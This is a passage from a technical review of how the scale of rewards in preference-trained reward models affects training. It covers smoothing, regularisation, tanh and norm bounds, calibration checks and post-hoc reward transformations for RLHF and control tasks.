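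The scale of the rewards also starts to matter. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) point out in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that rescaling rewards is normally equivalent to changing the noise in people's choices, but not when the loss contains another term. Suppose the model predicts the probability of a preference as σ(kΔ), where Δ is the difference in reward between the two options. Raising k from 1 to 4 allows the same predictions with rewards a quarter as large, and a penalty on their squares is then 16 times smaller.

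### Random answers and smoothed labels

Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. This caps the predicted preference at 95%, but it doesn't cap the rewards. If a pair is compared once and A is chosen, the loss is −log(0.05 + 0.9 × σ(Δ)), where Δ is the reward for A minus the reward for B. The loss still falls as Δ grows, approaching 0.051 instead of zero, but it never reaches a minimum.

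The term for random answers keeps occasional mistakes from shrinking large reward gaps much. When an annotator picks B although the model scores A 6 points higher, the push to narrow the gap is 0.043 with the term and 0.9975 without it, because the choice may have been careless. The fitted gaps are therefore wider. When 90% of annotators prefer A, the best gap rises from 2.20 to 2.83. At 95% it is infinite, because random answers alone can account for all the disagreement. Christiano and colleagues controlled the rewards by other means, including a penalty on the network's squared weights that they adjusted by comparing training loss with validation loss.

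Label smoothing has the opposite effect. Instead of treating the annotator's choice as certain, the engineer sets the target probability for the chosen response to 1 − ε, for a small ε such as 0.05. The loss on one comparison is then

−(1 − ε) × log σ(Δ) − ε × log σ(−Δ)

With a target probability of 1 − ε, the loss is lowest when the reward gap is log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.94 for ε = 0.05. *Command A* uses a target of 0.999, so its ε is 0.001. The table shows the best gap under each method for a pair with many comparisons.

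| Share choosing A | Plain loss | 10% random answers | Label smoothing, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.39 | 1.61 | 1.21 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 2.83 | 1.82 |
| 95% | 2.94 | infinite | 2.25 |
| 100% | infinite | infinite | 2.94 |

Modeling some answers as random is meant to correct for errors assumed to be in the data already, whereas label smoothing adds new errors. If annotators do misclick, the misclicks shrink the rewards and smoothing shrinks them further. Smoothing is still the better choice for someone who mainly wants finite gaps between rewards.

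The same idea can limit a policy directly. *Would I Lie To You?* (2024) describes training a language model to both write and score responses. It uses conservative DPO, which is DPO with smoothed labels, so that the policy moves only a fixed distance from the reference model. For example, with ε = 0.05 and β = 0.5, the target is to multiply the odds of the chosen response by 361, whereas ordinary DPO would keep increasing them.

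It is less clear whether random answers describe human error well. Knox and colleagues found no benefit from a random-answer term on 1,812 human preferences between short paths in a grid-world task. They attribute some apparent errors to the usual assumption that people compare the sum of rewards in each clip. In one of their examples, a car in the first clip speeds towards a brick wall, while a car in the second escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because it ends before the car hits the wall. Preferring the second is sensible, but the summed-reward model counts it as a mistake. A random-answer term would treat such choices as noise, while a better model of what people are judging could learn from them. However, the test covers only one simple task, and annotators who compare long chatbot answers may well make more careless errors.

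### Penalising the average reward in a batch

*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines where in the network the growing rewards come from. A reward is the product of the length (or norm) of the final layer's weight vector, the length of the hidden state that the language model produces for a response, and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. In models trained from four random seeds each, the length of the weight vector stayed near 1 throughout training. The distance between the hidden states of the chosen and rejected responses grew steadily and varied more widely as training went on, with a long tail of very large values.

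The paper explains the stable weight vector by its gradient, whose size is (1 − σ(Δ)) times the distance between the two hidden states, where Δ is the reward gap. Early in training the hidden states are close together, and later 1 − σ(Δ) is small, so the weights never get a large update. This shows that a network can scale up its reward gaps through the hidden states instead of the final layer's weights, which is consistent with the earlier argument about doubling those weights.

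Hong and colleagues propose that widely dispersed hidden-state lengths are a major cause of what they call over-optimisation, in which accuracy on familiar data rises while accuracy on unfamiliar data stagnates or falls. Their remedy is batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation (BSR), which adds this term to the logistic loss:

λ × (average reward of all responses in the batch)²

They say that this penalises outliers because its gradient for each response is proportional to that response's own reward. But differentiating the squared average gives the same gradient for every response in the batch, whatever its reward. For example, if a batch contains one pair with rewards of 50 and −50 and another with 30 and −30, the average is 0 and there is no penalty. The gradient they describe belongs to a penalty on the average of the squared rewards.

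As written, the BSR formula doesn't give separable data a finite optimum, because a pair's rewards can move apart symmetrically without increasing the penalty. But batches contain different random prompts, so keeping each batch's average near zero can discourage the model from giving some prompts much higher rewards than others. Comparisons within a prompt don't determine these differences between prompts. BSR could therefore reduce the dispersion that Hong and colleagues measured without directly limiting the gaps within pairs. The experiments are better evidence that BSR changes the trained model than that their explanation of why is correct.

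#### Tests on new prompts and new response styles

For the main experiment, Hong and colleagues trained Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 reward models of several sizes on 51,200 pairs from UltraFeedback, with responses from 17 language models. Another reward model, ArmoRM, labeled the pairs. They tested each model on familiar and new prompts, with responses either from the same 17 models or from four others.

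They compared BSR with the plain loss and three alternatives. The hinge loss stops widening the gap between the winner's reward, r_w, and the loser's, r_l, once it reaches a fixed size. The normalised loss divides this gap by √(r_w² + r_l²). The third alternative widens gaps more than usual by adding separate terms that push the winner's reward above zero and the loser's below it.

BSR agreed most closely with ArmoRM in all four settings. The hinge loss sometimes beat the plain loss on responses from new models, while the loss that widened gaps was always less accurate than the plain loss. These results fit the idea that excessive growth hurts generalisation. However, the normalised loss did worse than the plain loss everywhere, even though it limits growth most strictly. Hong and colleagues conclude that the length of the hidden state carries useful information. Another possible reason is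 that the normalised gap can't exceed √2, which caps predicted preferences at 80.4%.

Reward models trained with the plain loss did considerably worse on new response styles. On new prompts, the Kendall's τ between one reward model's rankings and ArmoRM's was 0.705 when the responses came from familiar models and 0.587 when they came from new ones. A τ of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relationship.

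#### Larger models and trained policies

Hong and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B with BSR on Skywork's set of about 80,000 preference pairs and compared it with Skywork's published model, trained with the plain loss. The table gives accuracy on RM-Bench, a test that groups pairs by difficulty.

| Penalty weight λ | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain loss) | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
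| 0.0001 | 47.9% | 74.3% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

The strongest penalty raised accuracy on hard pairs by 7.9 points and lowered it on easy pairs by 6.5, leaving the overall score unchanged. In RM-Bench's hard pairs, the better answer is written in a plainer style than the worse one, so the penalised model probably relied less on length and formatting. Hong and colleagues consider this a good trade because the benchmark's creators found that accuracy on hard pairs best predicts the quality of the trained policy, while accuracy on easy pairs hardly predicts it.

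The researchers also measured effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions that the hidden states occupy. The plain model's effective rank rose from 23.3 on the training data to 33.8 on RM-Bench, while the penalised model's barely changed, from 33.5 to 33.6. They interpreted the plain model's increase as a sign of overfitting.

Finally, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B policies against both 8B reward models, using λ = 0.001. On AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for answer length, the win rate rose from 2.59% before reinforcement learning to 8.41% with the plain reward model and 9.02% with BSR. The paper's "7% gain" is the relative difference between the two models; the absolute difference is 0.6 percentage points. Average answer length differed much more, at 2,180 with the plain model and 1,337 with BSR. In a separate run with smaller reward models, the policy's ArmoRM score levelled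 off in the second half of training under the plain model but kept rising under BSR.

### The case for leaving rewards unbounded

The experiments with BSR support restraining rewards, but none of them requires a fixed maximum, and a fixed maximum has drawbacks. An unbounded model can represent a preference that only one annotator in 10,000 rejects, which takes a reward gap of 9.2. It can also represent many small preferences that add up to a large difference. Suppose people prefer each of 50 essays to the next 60% of the time. Each gap is only 0.41, but the best and worst essays are 19.9 apart. With R = 10, the model would have to fit all 50 essays into about half that range and predict 55% for every neighbouring pair.

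For a range of 20, κ is 485 million, but annotators can still measure the whole distance by comparing neighbouring responses, as with the intermediate responses described earlier. With 400 comparisons of each pair, or 19,600 in total, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.7 and a negligible chance of being infinite.

Bong and Rinaldo prove an error bound that assumes no maximum reward. It depends on the reward gaps between items that annotators compare, not on the gap between the best and worst items overall. Their proof can't rely on a minimum curvature of the loss, so they measure error with a function that grows quadratically near the true rewards and only linearly further away. They also object to assuming a limit on rewards, because engineers rarely know a suitable one in advance and because in large populations, such as the players of an online game, the gap between best and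 worst tends to grow as more join.

An unbounded output layer also does not saturate, so when the model ranks a pair wrongly, the loss gradient reaches the rest of the network undiminished.

The advantages of unbounded rewards depend on having enough close comparisons and enough disagreement to determine the gaps between rewards. When the dataset is sparse and the network can memorise it, the scale of the rewards depends mostly on how long the network is trained.

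### Losses that ask for wider gaps

Some engineers widen the gaps on purpose. Researchers at Meta did so for Llama 2 in 2023 by subtracting a margin m inside the logistic function:

−log σ(Δ − m)

In one set of margins, Afsharrad and colleagues used 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". With a margin of 3, the model needs a reward gap of 6 to reach the loss it would otherwise have at 3. If 95% of annotators choose A and all label it "significantly better", the best gap rises from 2.94 to 5.89. The margin uses the recorded strength of a preference, but there is still no finite best gap when annotators are unanimous, and Meta's researchers reported that the margin pushed scores towards two extreme clusters.

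Afsharrad and colleagues compared the margin loss with three other ways of using graded labels. A scaled loss multiplies the ordinary loss by 1 to 3 according to the strength of the preference. Soft labels set a target probability for each strength, such as 0.95 for the strongest and 0.65 for the weakest, which imply finite reward gaps of 2.94 and 0.62. The fourth method is their own ordinal model. They trained three base models on each of two datasets. The table averages the six RewardBench scores for each method. It also shows how well the reward gaps predicted the preference strength that annotators recorded on a seven-level scale for 448 new pairs. For the first three methods, they fitted the thresholds between levels after training.

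| Method | RewardBench accuracy | Exact level | Within one level | Average error in levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 75.4% | 16.1% | 48.7% | 2.18 |
| Scaled loss | 76.8% | 10.9% | 37.1% | 2.67 |
| Soft labels | 73.8% | 12.9% | 47.8% | 1.73 |
| Ordinal model | 78.5% | 29.7% | 72.5% | 1.06 |

The margin loss, which trains for wider gaps between rewards, ordered responses better than soft labels in four of the six settings, although the results varied widely between base models. The comparison didn't include the plain logistic loss, so the effect of the margin by itself is unclear. The sizes of the gaps were less reliable than the ordering. The margin model's predictions were off by more than two levels on average, compared with about one for the ordinal model, which learned from the data how large a gap each label should represent.

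## How is a hard bound built into a reward model, and how can its size be checked?

A hard bound makes rewards outside a fixed range impossible, whereas the penalties and smoothed labels in the previous section only discourage large rewards. Engineers can impose one by passing the network's raw output, z, through a function with a limited range, or by limiting the lengths of the vectors whose product gives the reward. Both methods can produce the same range R, and therefore the same maximum predicted preference probability, but they differ in how much of the loss gradient reaches the network.

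### Tanh and sigmoid outputs

A scaled tanh output sets the reward to

r = (R/2) × tanh(z)

The tanh function rises from −1 to 1, so the reward lies between −R/2 and R/2. When the loss pushes on the reward, the chain rule gives the push that reaches z:

size of the gradient at z = (1 − σ(Δ)) × (R/2) × (1 − tanh²z)

Loss saturation shrinks the first factor, and output saturation shrinks the last. Since tanh(z) = 2r/R, the last factor equals 1 − (2r/R)². It is 0.75 for a reward halfway from the centre to the limit, 0.19 at 90% of the way and 0.02 at 99%.

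An output of R × σ(z), which lies between 0 and R, is equivalent to (R/2) × tanh(z) except for the scale of z and a shift of R/2. This follows from tanh(z) = 2σ(2z) − 1, and the shift cancels in every comparison. The sigmoid version has a slope of R/4 at z = 0, compared with R/2 for the tanh version, so it starts out learning more slowly at the same learning rate.

Suppose R = 10 and the model has confidently ranked a pair incorrectly, with the winner at z = −3 and the loser at z = 3. Their rewards are −4.98 and 4.98, so the gap is −9.95 and the loss gradient is 0.99995, almost its maximum. But the derivative of each reward with respect to its z is (R/2)(1 − tanh²(3)) = 5 × 0.0099 ≈ 0.049, so only about 5% of the loss gradient reaches each z.

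The table shows how long gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 takes to make the two rewards in such a pair equal. The calculation treats the two raw outputs as free parameters. The last column gives the time for an unbounded model that starts from the same two rewards.

| Raw outputs | Starting gap | Gradient reaching each z | Steps to a tie, tanh | Steps to a tie, unbounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
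| −1 and 1 | −7.6 | 2.1 | 30 | 430 |
| −2 and 2 | −9.6 | 0.35 | 160 | 530 |
| −3 and 3 | −9.95 | 0.049 | 1,040 | 550 |
| −4 and 4 | −9.99 | 0.0067 | 7,500 | 550 |
| −5 and 5 | −9.999 | 0.0009 | 55,000 | 550 |

The tanh model corrects mild errors faster than the unbounded one, because the factor R/2 magnifies the gradient near the centre. When the raw outputs z are at ±3, it takes about twice as long as the unbounded model, and each further unit away from zero makes it about seven times slower. Slow correction is therefore a real risk, but how serious it is depends on how far from zero training has pushed the raw outputs.

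In a real network, all the pairs share parameters, so the wrong pair's influence on an update depends on how large its gradient is relative to the others. A correctly ranked pair at z = 0.5 and −0.5 produces a gradient of 0.038 on each raw output, nearly as much as the confidently wrong pair at ±3. Without the tanh, the wrong pair's gradient would be about 100 times the correct pair's. Adam doesn't restore that ratio, because it rescales gradients per parameter, not per pair.

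Narrowing the reward range moves the raw outputs further from zero. If annotators are unanimous about a pair, no finite raw output z minimizes the loss, because the reward approaches its limit without reaching it. With R = 10, the loss gradient fades as the gap between the rewards widens, and the raw outputs are at about ±0.9 after 10,000 steps with a step size of 0.01. With R = 2, the loss gradient can't fall below 0.119, so training keeps moving the raw outputs apart, and they reach about ±2.3 in the same number of steps. An engineer who narrows the range to avoid loss saturation can therefore get output saturation instead.

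Rounding can remove the gradient altogether. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language-model training, tanh(z) rounds to exactly 1 once z exceeds about 3.5. The slope is then zero, and all responses with raw outputs above this threshold get the same reward. Computing the output layer in 32-bit precision raises the threshold to about 9.

### Clipping and norm limits

Clipping leaves the raw output z unchanged between −R/2 and R/2 and replaces any value outside that range with the nearer limit. It also blocks the loss gradient for outputs outside the range. If the winner's raw output is below −R/2 and the loser's is above R/2, the pair has a very large loss but contributes nothing to training. The model can correct the ordering only if other pairs happen to move the shared parameters in the right direction. All responses beyond the same limit also get the same reward, so the model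 can't rank them against each other.

An advantage of clipping over tanh is that the gradient for a correctly ranked pair is zero once the pair has crossed both limits, so the pair's raw outputs are no longer pushed outward. With tanh, they can keep drifting for as long as training continues.

A norm limit bounds the reward by limiting the lengths of the vectors that produce it. If the reward is the product of a weight vector of length at most B and a hidden state of length at most L, it lies between −BL and BL, so R = 2BL. Zhu and colleagues define their bounded rewards this way. After each training step, the training code shortens the weight vector to length B if it has grown longer. This scales all the rewards down by the same factor, which preserves their relative spacing, whereas tanh compresses extreme rewards the most. A response also doesn't lose its gradient just because its own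 reward is high, as it can with tanh.

Limiting the weights alone doesn't bound the reward, because the hidden states can grow instead, as Hong and colleagues observed in language models. An engineer can also fix the length of the hidden states, but this discards whatever information that length carries.

Some small networks already have bounded hidden states. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) describes baseline reward models with a last hidden layer of 64 tanh units, followed by a linear output. Each unit lies between −1 and 1, so the hidden state's length is at most √64 = 8, and limiting the output weight vector to a length of 0.625 would give R = 10. The baselines don't limit the output weights and train for 1,000 passes without weight decay, so their rewards can keep growing.

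Rewards span the full range of 2BL only if some hidden states point directly along the weight vector and others point directly against it. If the cosine of the angle between the hidden state and the weight vector only varies between −0.2 and 0.2, the rewards use a fifth of that range. Finding the actual spread of a norm-limited model's rewards therefore requires measuring them, not just calculating the range from B and L.

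### Rewards summed over a segment

In control tasks, the network usually scores single steps, while people compare whole segments of behaviour. The model adds up the step rewards to predict which segment people will choose. The bound applies to each step, so the gap between two totals can still be large enough to saturate the loss. With 50 steps and rewards in [−1, 1], a segment's total lies between −50 and 50, and the gap between two segments can reach 100. An average difference of 0.2 per step, a tenth of the largest possible, already gives a gap of 10, where the loss gradient is 0.000045.

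Norm limits also cap the reward gap, which sets a minimum curvature for the logistic function. For trajectories of H steps, the largest gap in Zhu and colleagues' setting is 2HLB, so the smallest curvature is 1/(2 + e^(2HLB) + e^(−2HLB)). The constant printed in their lemma is presumably a misprint, because it omits the e^(2HLB) term and would therefore exceed 1/4, the logistic function's highest curvature.

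A bound on each step's reward still limits how much of a preference the model can attribute to one step. Two step rewards in [−1, 1] differ by at most 2, so a gap of 10 between two segments' total rewards must come from at least five steps, while an unbounded model could attribute the whole gap to one.

Dividing the total changes the range. The table gives R for a segment when each step reward is a tanh between −1 and 1.

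| Segment score | 10 steps | 25 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 20 | 50 | 100 |
| Sum divided by √(number of steps) | 6.3 | 10 | 14.1 |
| Average | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The middle row suits step rewards that vary independently, because the typical gap between two sums grows with the square root of the length. If one robot runs faster throughout, the gap grows in proportion to the length, and averaging is the better correction. But a plain average of tanh outputs has R = 2, so the model can't predict a preference probability above 88.1%. Multiplying the average by 5 gives R = 10 for any length.

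When all segments have the same length, averaging and summing differ only by a constant factor, but that factor affects training. With an average over 25 steps, each step reward receives a twenty-fifth of the gradient and must be 25 times as large as with a sum to give the same predicted preference. The policy trains on the step rewards, so any penalty or bonus in its objective must be rescaled to match.

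In *To Go Far, Go Together*, Kim and Choi (2026) average step rewards over segments of 25 steps. Each step reward can be any real number, so averaging does not bound the result. They standardise the rewards after fitting.

### What control systems do

*PEBBLE* (2021) presents a method that uses comparisons of short clips to train simulated robots to walk and handle objects. Its reward model is an ensemble of three networks, each with a tanh output, which keeps the reward for each step between -1 and 1. Clips have 50 steps in the locomotion tasks and 10 in the manipulation tasks, so the summed reward over a clip has a range of 100 or 20.

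Later systems kept this design. *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (2024) uses three tanh networks and segments of 10 steps. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) builds on *PEBBLE*'s reward model and ends each of its three networks with a tanh.

The papers give only brief reasons for using tanh. *PEBBLE* and the 2024 system both mention stability, but in a sentence that also covers the use of an ensemble, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit they attribute to the bound. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) calls tanh a common choice and says it aligns the scales of the networks in an ensemble. Aligning them makes sense because a network whose rewards are ten times as large as the others' dominates the average. But tanh only gives the networks the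 same limits, so one can still use the full range while another stays between −0.1 and 0.1.

The bound may also help *PEBBLE* train the policy. The robot learns from stored experience, and the algorithm recalculates all the stored rewards whenever the reward model changes. With tanh outputs and a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted total of future rewards stays between −100 and 100, so a new reward model can't push the values that the policy's learning algorithm has to predict outside that range.

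*PEBBLE*'s ablation experiments vary the relabelling of stored experience, the pre-training, the choice of queries and the length of the segments. None removes the tanh, so they can't isolate its effect. Longer segments worked better than single steps on a four-legged walking task, which *PEBBLE* attributes to the extra context. But moving from one step to 50 also widens the range R from 2 to 100, and some of the improvement may have come from that. The scripted teacher in that experiment never made mistakes, and a model with R = 2 can't closely match such a teacher.

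A bounded reward doesn't always imply a bounded preference. Choi and colleagues replace the Bradley-Terry exponentials with the rewards themselves, so that

P(A beats B) = r_A / (r_A + r_B)

where both rewards are positive. Totals of 1 and 0.01 then give a prediction of 99%, and the prediction can get as close to certainty as one likes if the loser's total approaches zero. The logarithm of the reward plays the role of the usual Bradley-Terry reward. If totals lie between 0.1 and 20, the equivalent range is log(20/0.1), or 5.3. With this formula an engineer has to set a lower limit above zero as well as an upper one.

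### Choosing the range

The first step is to measure how often careful labellers contradict a clear preference. One group of labellers can pick out pairs in which one response is plainly better, and a second group can then judge those pairs without seeing the first group's answers. The groups have to be separate because using the same choices to select the clear pairs and to measure disagreement would exclude most of the disagreement.

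Suppose the second group makes 400 judgements and contradicts the first group in six of them. The disagreement rate is 1.5%, which corresponds to a gap of 4.2. A 95% interval for the rate is about 0.55% to 3.2%, which corresponds to gaps of 5.2 to 3.4. If none of the 400 judgements contradicts the first group, the rate is probably below 0.75%. That would make the gap at least 4.9, with no upper limit from the data.

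Only pairs that people actually judged should count as evidence of agreement. Choi and colleagues insert each new segment into a ranked list by binary search, so ranking 100 segments takes at most 573 judgements. The list then supplies all 4,950 pairs for training. Most of these labels are inferred from the order, so their perfect consistency doesn't show that people would agree about them.

The reason labellers dissent also matters, as Kim and Choi's simulated users illustrate. A user's satisfaction with each step lies between 0 and 1, later steps count for more, and the simulation multiplies the difference between two segments' totals by 12 before applying the logistic function. The resulting gap can be as large as 111. But the simulation then flips 10% of the definite labels at random, so no preference is more than 90% consistent, and the Bradley-Terry gap that best fits a 90% preference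 is 2.2. If human labellers misclick in this way, the measured dissent reflects their carelessness, and the responses may be much further apart in quality than the fitted gap.

The next step is to allow for chains of comparisons, since a range that fits each pair can be too narrow for all the responses together. Suppose labellers typically prefer the best of five responses to the second 85% of the time, the second to the third 80%, the third to the fourth 75% and the fourth to the fifth 85%. The corresponding reward gaps add up to 6.0, which is more than the 4.2 from the clear pairs. The range should be somewhat wider than 6.0, for example 8. With a tanh output, the best and worst responses are then three quarters of the way from the centre to the limits, where the slope is 44% of its value at the centre.

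That margin also has to allow for differences between prompts. Comparisons within a prompt leave its average reward undetermined, but the same hard bound applies to every prompt. If the limits are −4 and 4 and one prompt's rewards run from −3 to 3, another prompt's rewards with the same spread can sit at most 1 higher or lower. The network can learn to centre every prompt's rewards, but doing so doesn't lower the loss until the bound is already compressing some of them.

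The estimate of 8 is a starting point, which an engineer can test by refitting the model with ranges of 4, 8 and 16 and with no bound, keeping the data order, random seeds and number of steps the same. Changing the range R in (R/2) × tanh(z) also changes the slope at z = 0, and so the effective learning rate. Using (R/2) × tanh(2z/R) avoids this, because its slope at z = 0 is 1 for every R.

### Comparing the refitted models

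Held-out loss is the most direct way to compare ranges, but it hardly changes once the range is wide enough for most pairs, because it contains little information about large gaps. If ranges of 8 and 16 give the same loss, the choice depends on how the engineer will use the rewards. Training with a KL penalty magnifies errors in large gaps, which favours the narrower range. A system that picks the best of several answers mainly needs to avoid ties, so the wider range is safer.

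A calibration check compares the model's predicted probabilities with annotators' choices. The engineer groups held-out pairs by the model's confidence and counts how often people choose the response it scores higher. Suppose the model's average probability for that response is 98% in a group of 200 pairs. If the model is well calibrated, annotators should choose the other response in about four pairs, with a standard deviation of about two. Twelve such pairs would be strong evidence of overconfidence.

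An engineer can measure the overall error in scale by multiplying every predicted gap Δ by the same number a and finding the a that gives the lowest loss on held-out pairs. A value above 1 means the model's gaps are too small, and a value below 1 means they are too large. In the earlier example with three items and R = 4, the fitted gaps were 2, 2 and 4, and a = 1.47 restores all three true preference rates. For the network that memorised its training data and predicted gaps of 6.9 on new pairs while ranking only 75% of them correctly, a is 0.16. The engineer should fit a on one part of the held-out data and report the loss on another.

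Calibration is especially worth checking on unfamiliar responses. Hong and colleagues' 2025 reward models agreed less with their reference model on responses from new language models, so a reward scale that suits familiar responses is likely to be too wide for new ones. In the 2026 experiments by Afsharrad and colleagues, the plain Bradley-Terry model's mistakes on RewardBench had an average gap of 3.8. At that gap, a calibrated model is wrong about once in 46 comparisons. Neither result fully tests calibration, which also depends on the model's confidence on the pairs it ranked correctly. But a mistake with a gap of 3.8 adds 3.8 to the loss, which is 3.1 more than a 50% guess would add. A correct prediction lowers the loss by at most 0.69 compared with that guess, so each such mistake cancels the benefit of at least four correct predictions.

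Held-out labels can be used to check the size of the bound only if they are as noisy as the judgments of the people the model is meant to predict. Many experiments on control tasks use a scripted teacher that always prefers the segment with the higher true reward. Its labels never contradict each other, so a perfectly calibrated model would need infinite reward gaps between segments, and held-out data can't be used to find a suitable finite range.

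#### Why accuracy and policy scores are not enough

Accuracy doesn't depend on the reward scale, and with summed segments it can be high even when individual step rewards are wrong. *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a test of the standard method, which predicts preferences from summed step rewards, on a small gambling task with 500 random seeds. The method got every preference label right in every run, but in almost half of the runs it overestimated the reward of the action that should have scored lower.

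The trained policy's performance can't settle the question because it depends on too many other things. All of Kim and Choi's reward models reached at least 90% accuracy on held-out pairs, but policies trained directly on them achieved average user satisfaction of only 0.14 to 0.35, on a scale from 0 to 1. When Kim and Choi started each user's training from a policy already trained for someone else, average satisfaction was 0.25 to 0.52 with the same reward models, so an engineer who had seen only the lower scores might have blamed the rewards.

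Normalising rewards before policy training can also hide or exaggerate the effect of a bound. *Hindsight Preference Learning* reports two scores for the same baseline method on one hopping-robot dataset, 11.6 from an earlier paper and 64.3 from a new implementation. It describes reward normalisation as a design choice that can strongly affect results. Comparisons of reward ranges that use policy scores should therefore keep the normalisation fixed.

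Performance on some benchmarks hardly depends on the reward. Choi and colleagues cite findings that common offline algorithms can produce good policies on D4RL, a widely used collection of control datasets, even when the reward is zero, random or negative, so they built new datasets. Good results on D4RL may therefore not show that a reward model's range is harmless.

### Signs of a wrong range

The checks give different results for a range that is too narrow and one that is too wide.

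| What to measure | Range too narrow | Range too wide |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of rewards | Many rewards close to the limits | Few rewards near the limits on familiar data, extreme ones on new data |
| Best multiplier a on held-out pairs | Above 1 | Below 1 |
| Effect of raising R | Training and held-out loss both fall | Training loss falls, held-out loss stays level or rises |
| Loss gradient, 1 − σ(Δ) | Stays large on pairs about which people agree | Close to zero on most training pairs |
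| Slope of the tanh, 1 − tanh²z | Close to zero for many responses | Close to 1 for most responses |

No single row is conclusive. Rewards also pile up at the limits when a tanh model trains for too long, or when the rewards for all the responses to a prompt have drifted to one side. In the second case, the rewards at the limits belong to all the responses to a few prompts rather than the best responses to many. Overconfidence on new data often comes from memorisation, in which case stopping training earlier may help more than narrowing the reward range.

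One model can also show both problems. With R = 4, it can't predict more than 98.2% for a familiar pair on which 99.9% of people agree, yet it predicts 95% for pairs in a new style that it ranks correctly only 70% of the time. No single range would fix both errors. The multiplier a might be close to 1 when averaged over all the data, but calculating it separately for familiar and new responses shows the difference.

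The last two rows of the table take little compute to record during training and are most useful for pairs that the model ranks wrongly. If the loss gradient on those pairs is near 1 and the slope of the tanh is near 0, the model learns almost nothing from its worst mistakes. Widening the range of (R/2) × tanh(2z/R) helps only if the raw outputs don't grow in proportion. A small penalty on z² is more direct because it pulls the raw outputs back to where the tanh is steep.

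## Does it help to bound the reward after the model has been trained?

Engineers can train an unbounded reward model and then bound only the reward that the policy trains on. This leaves the preference loss unchanged and lets them try several bounds without retraining the reward model. Bounding at this stage can't correct the reward model's mistakes, but it can limit how strongly the policy responds to them.

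### How far a bounded reward can move the policy

Written with its normalising constant Z, the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty is

π(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where π_ref is the reference policy and Z is the average of e^(r/β) over its responses. Suppose every reward lies between a and a + R. Then e^(r(y)/β) is at most e^((a+R)/β), and Z is at least e^(a/β), so

π(y) / π_ref(y) ≤ e^(R/β)

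Each response's probability stays between e^(−R/β) and e^(R/β) times its probability under the reference policy. With R = 1, the upper limit is about 2.7 for β = 1 and about 22,000 for β = 0.1.

Whether a factor of 22,000 is safe depends on how rare the bad responses were to begin with. Suppose the reward model gives one kind of nonsense the maximum reward of 1 and everything else 0. The table shows how often the best policy produces that nonsense.

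| Share under the reference policy | Share with β = 1 | Share with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 2.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.03% | 69% |
| 1 in 100 | 2.7% | 99.6% |

The factor applies to a whole response. If the response has 200 tokens (the word fragments a language model generates one at a time), a factor of 22,000 makes each token only about 5% more likely on average.

The bound also doesn't correct the reward model when it ranks two samples in the wrong order. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, uses the same formula to show that the policy will favour the worse of two samples whenever the reward model scores it higher. A bound limits how much the policy favours that sample.

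This guarantee applies to the exact optimum, which training may never reach. A weaker guarantee applies to any policy whose average reward minus the KL penalty is at least as high as the reference policy's. Such a policy's average reward can exceed the reference policy's by at most R, so its KL divergence from the reference policy can't exceed R/β.

### Sigmoid and log-sigmoid rewards

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose a transformation called Preference as Reward (PAR). For each prompt, the reference policy generates M responses with rewards r₁ to r_M, and the policy trains on

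[σ(r − r₁) + … + σ(r − r_M)] / M

Each term is the reward model's predicted probability that the new response beats one of the reference responses. The average therefore estimates a win rate, which the squared loss of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues optimises without a reward model.

Subtracting the reference rewards matters because preference comparisons don't determine where zero lies on each prompt's reward scale. Without the subtraction, the rewards for some prompts would fall on the steep part of the sigmoid and those for others on its flat ends. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, an uncentred sigmoid did much worse than PAR. PAR worked about as well with one reference response as with ten.

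Centring also tightens the guarantee. When two responses from the reference policy are compared, their predicted chances of winning add up to 1, so with many reference responses the reference policy's average PAR reward is 0.5. Since an average of exponentials is at least the exponential of the average, Z is at least e^(0.5/β). No response then becomes more than e^(0.5/β) times as likely as under the reference policy, which is 148 times for β = 0.1.

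An older transformation comes from Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. They start from the policy they want. Call a response good if it would beat a chosen reference response with reward r_ref. The aim is to sample from the reference policy, but with each response weighted by its probability of being good, raised to the power 1/β. This matches the KL-penalised optimum when the reward is the logarithm of that probability:

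transformed reward = log σ(r − r_ref)

This reward has an upper limit of 0 but no lower limit. It falls almost one for one with r far below the reference and hardly changes far above it. In their example, one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. With β = 1, the raw rewards raise the odds of the second response against the first about tenfold, although a person would see little difference between the two. The transformed rewards raise those odds by 1%.

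An upper limit on the reward is enough to limit how much more common any response can become, provided that the reference policy already produces some decent ones. Wang and colleagues usually set r_ref at the 85th percentile of the reference policy's rewards. Then 15% of its responses have a transformed reward of at least log 0.5, so Z is at least 0.15 × 0.5^(1/β). A response's probability can therefore grow by a factor of at most 2^(1/β)/0.15, which is about 13 for β = 1 and 6,800 for β = 0.1. The transformed reward has no lower limit, so a terrible response can become as rare as the reward model's score implies.

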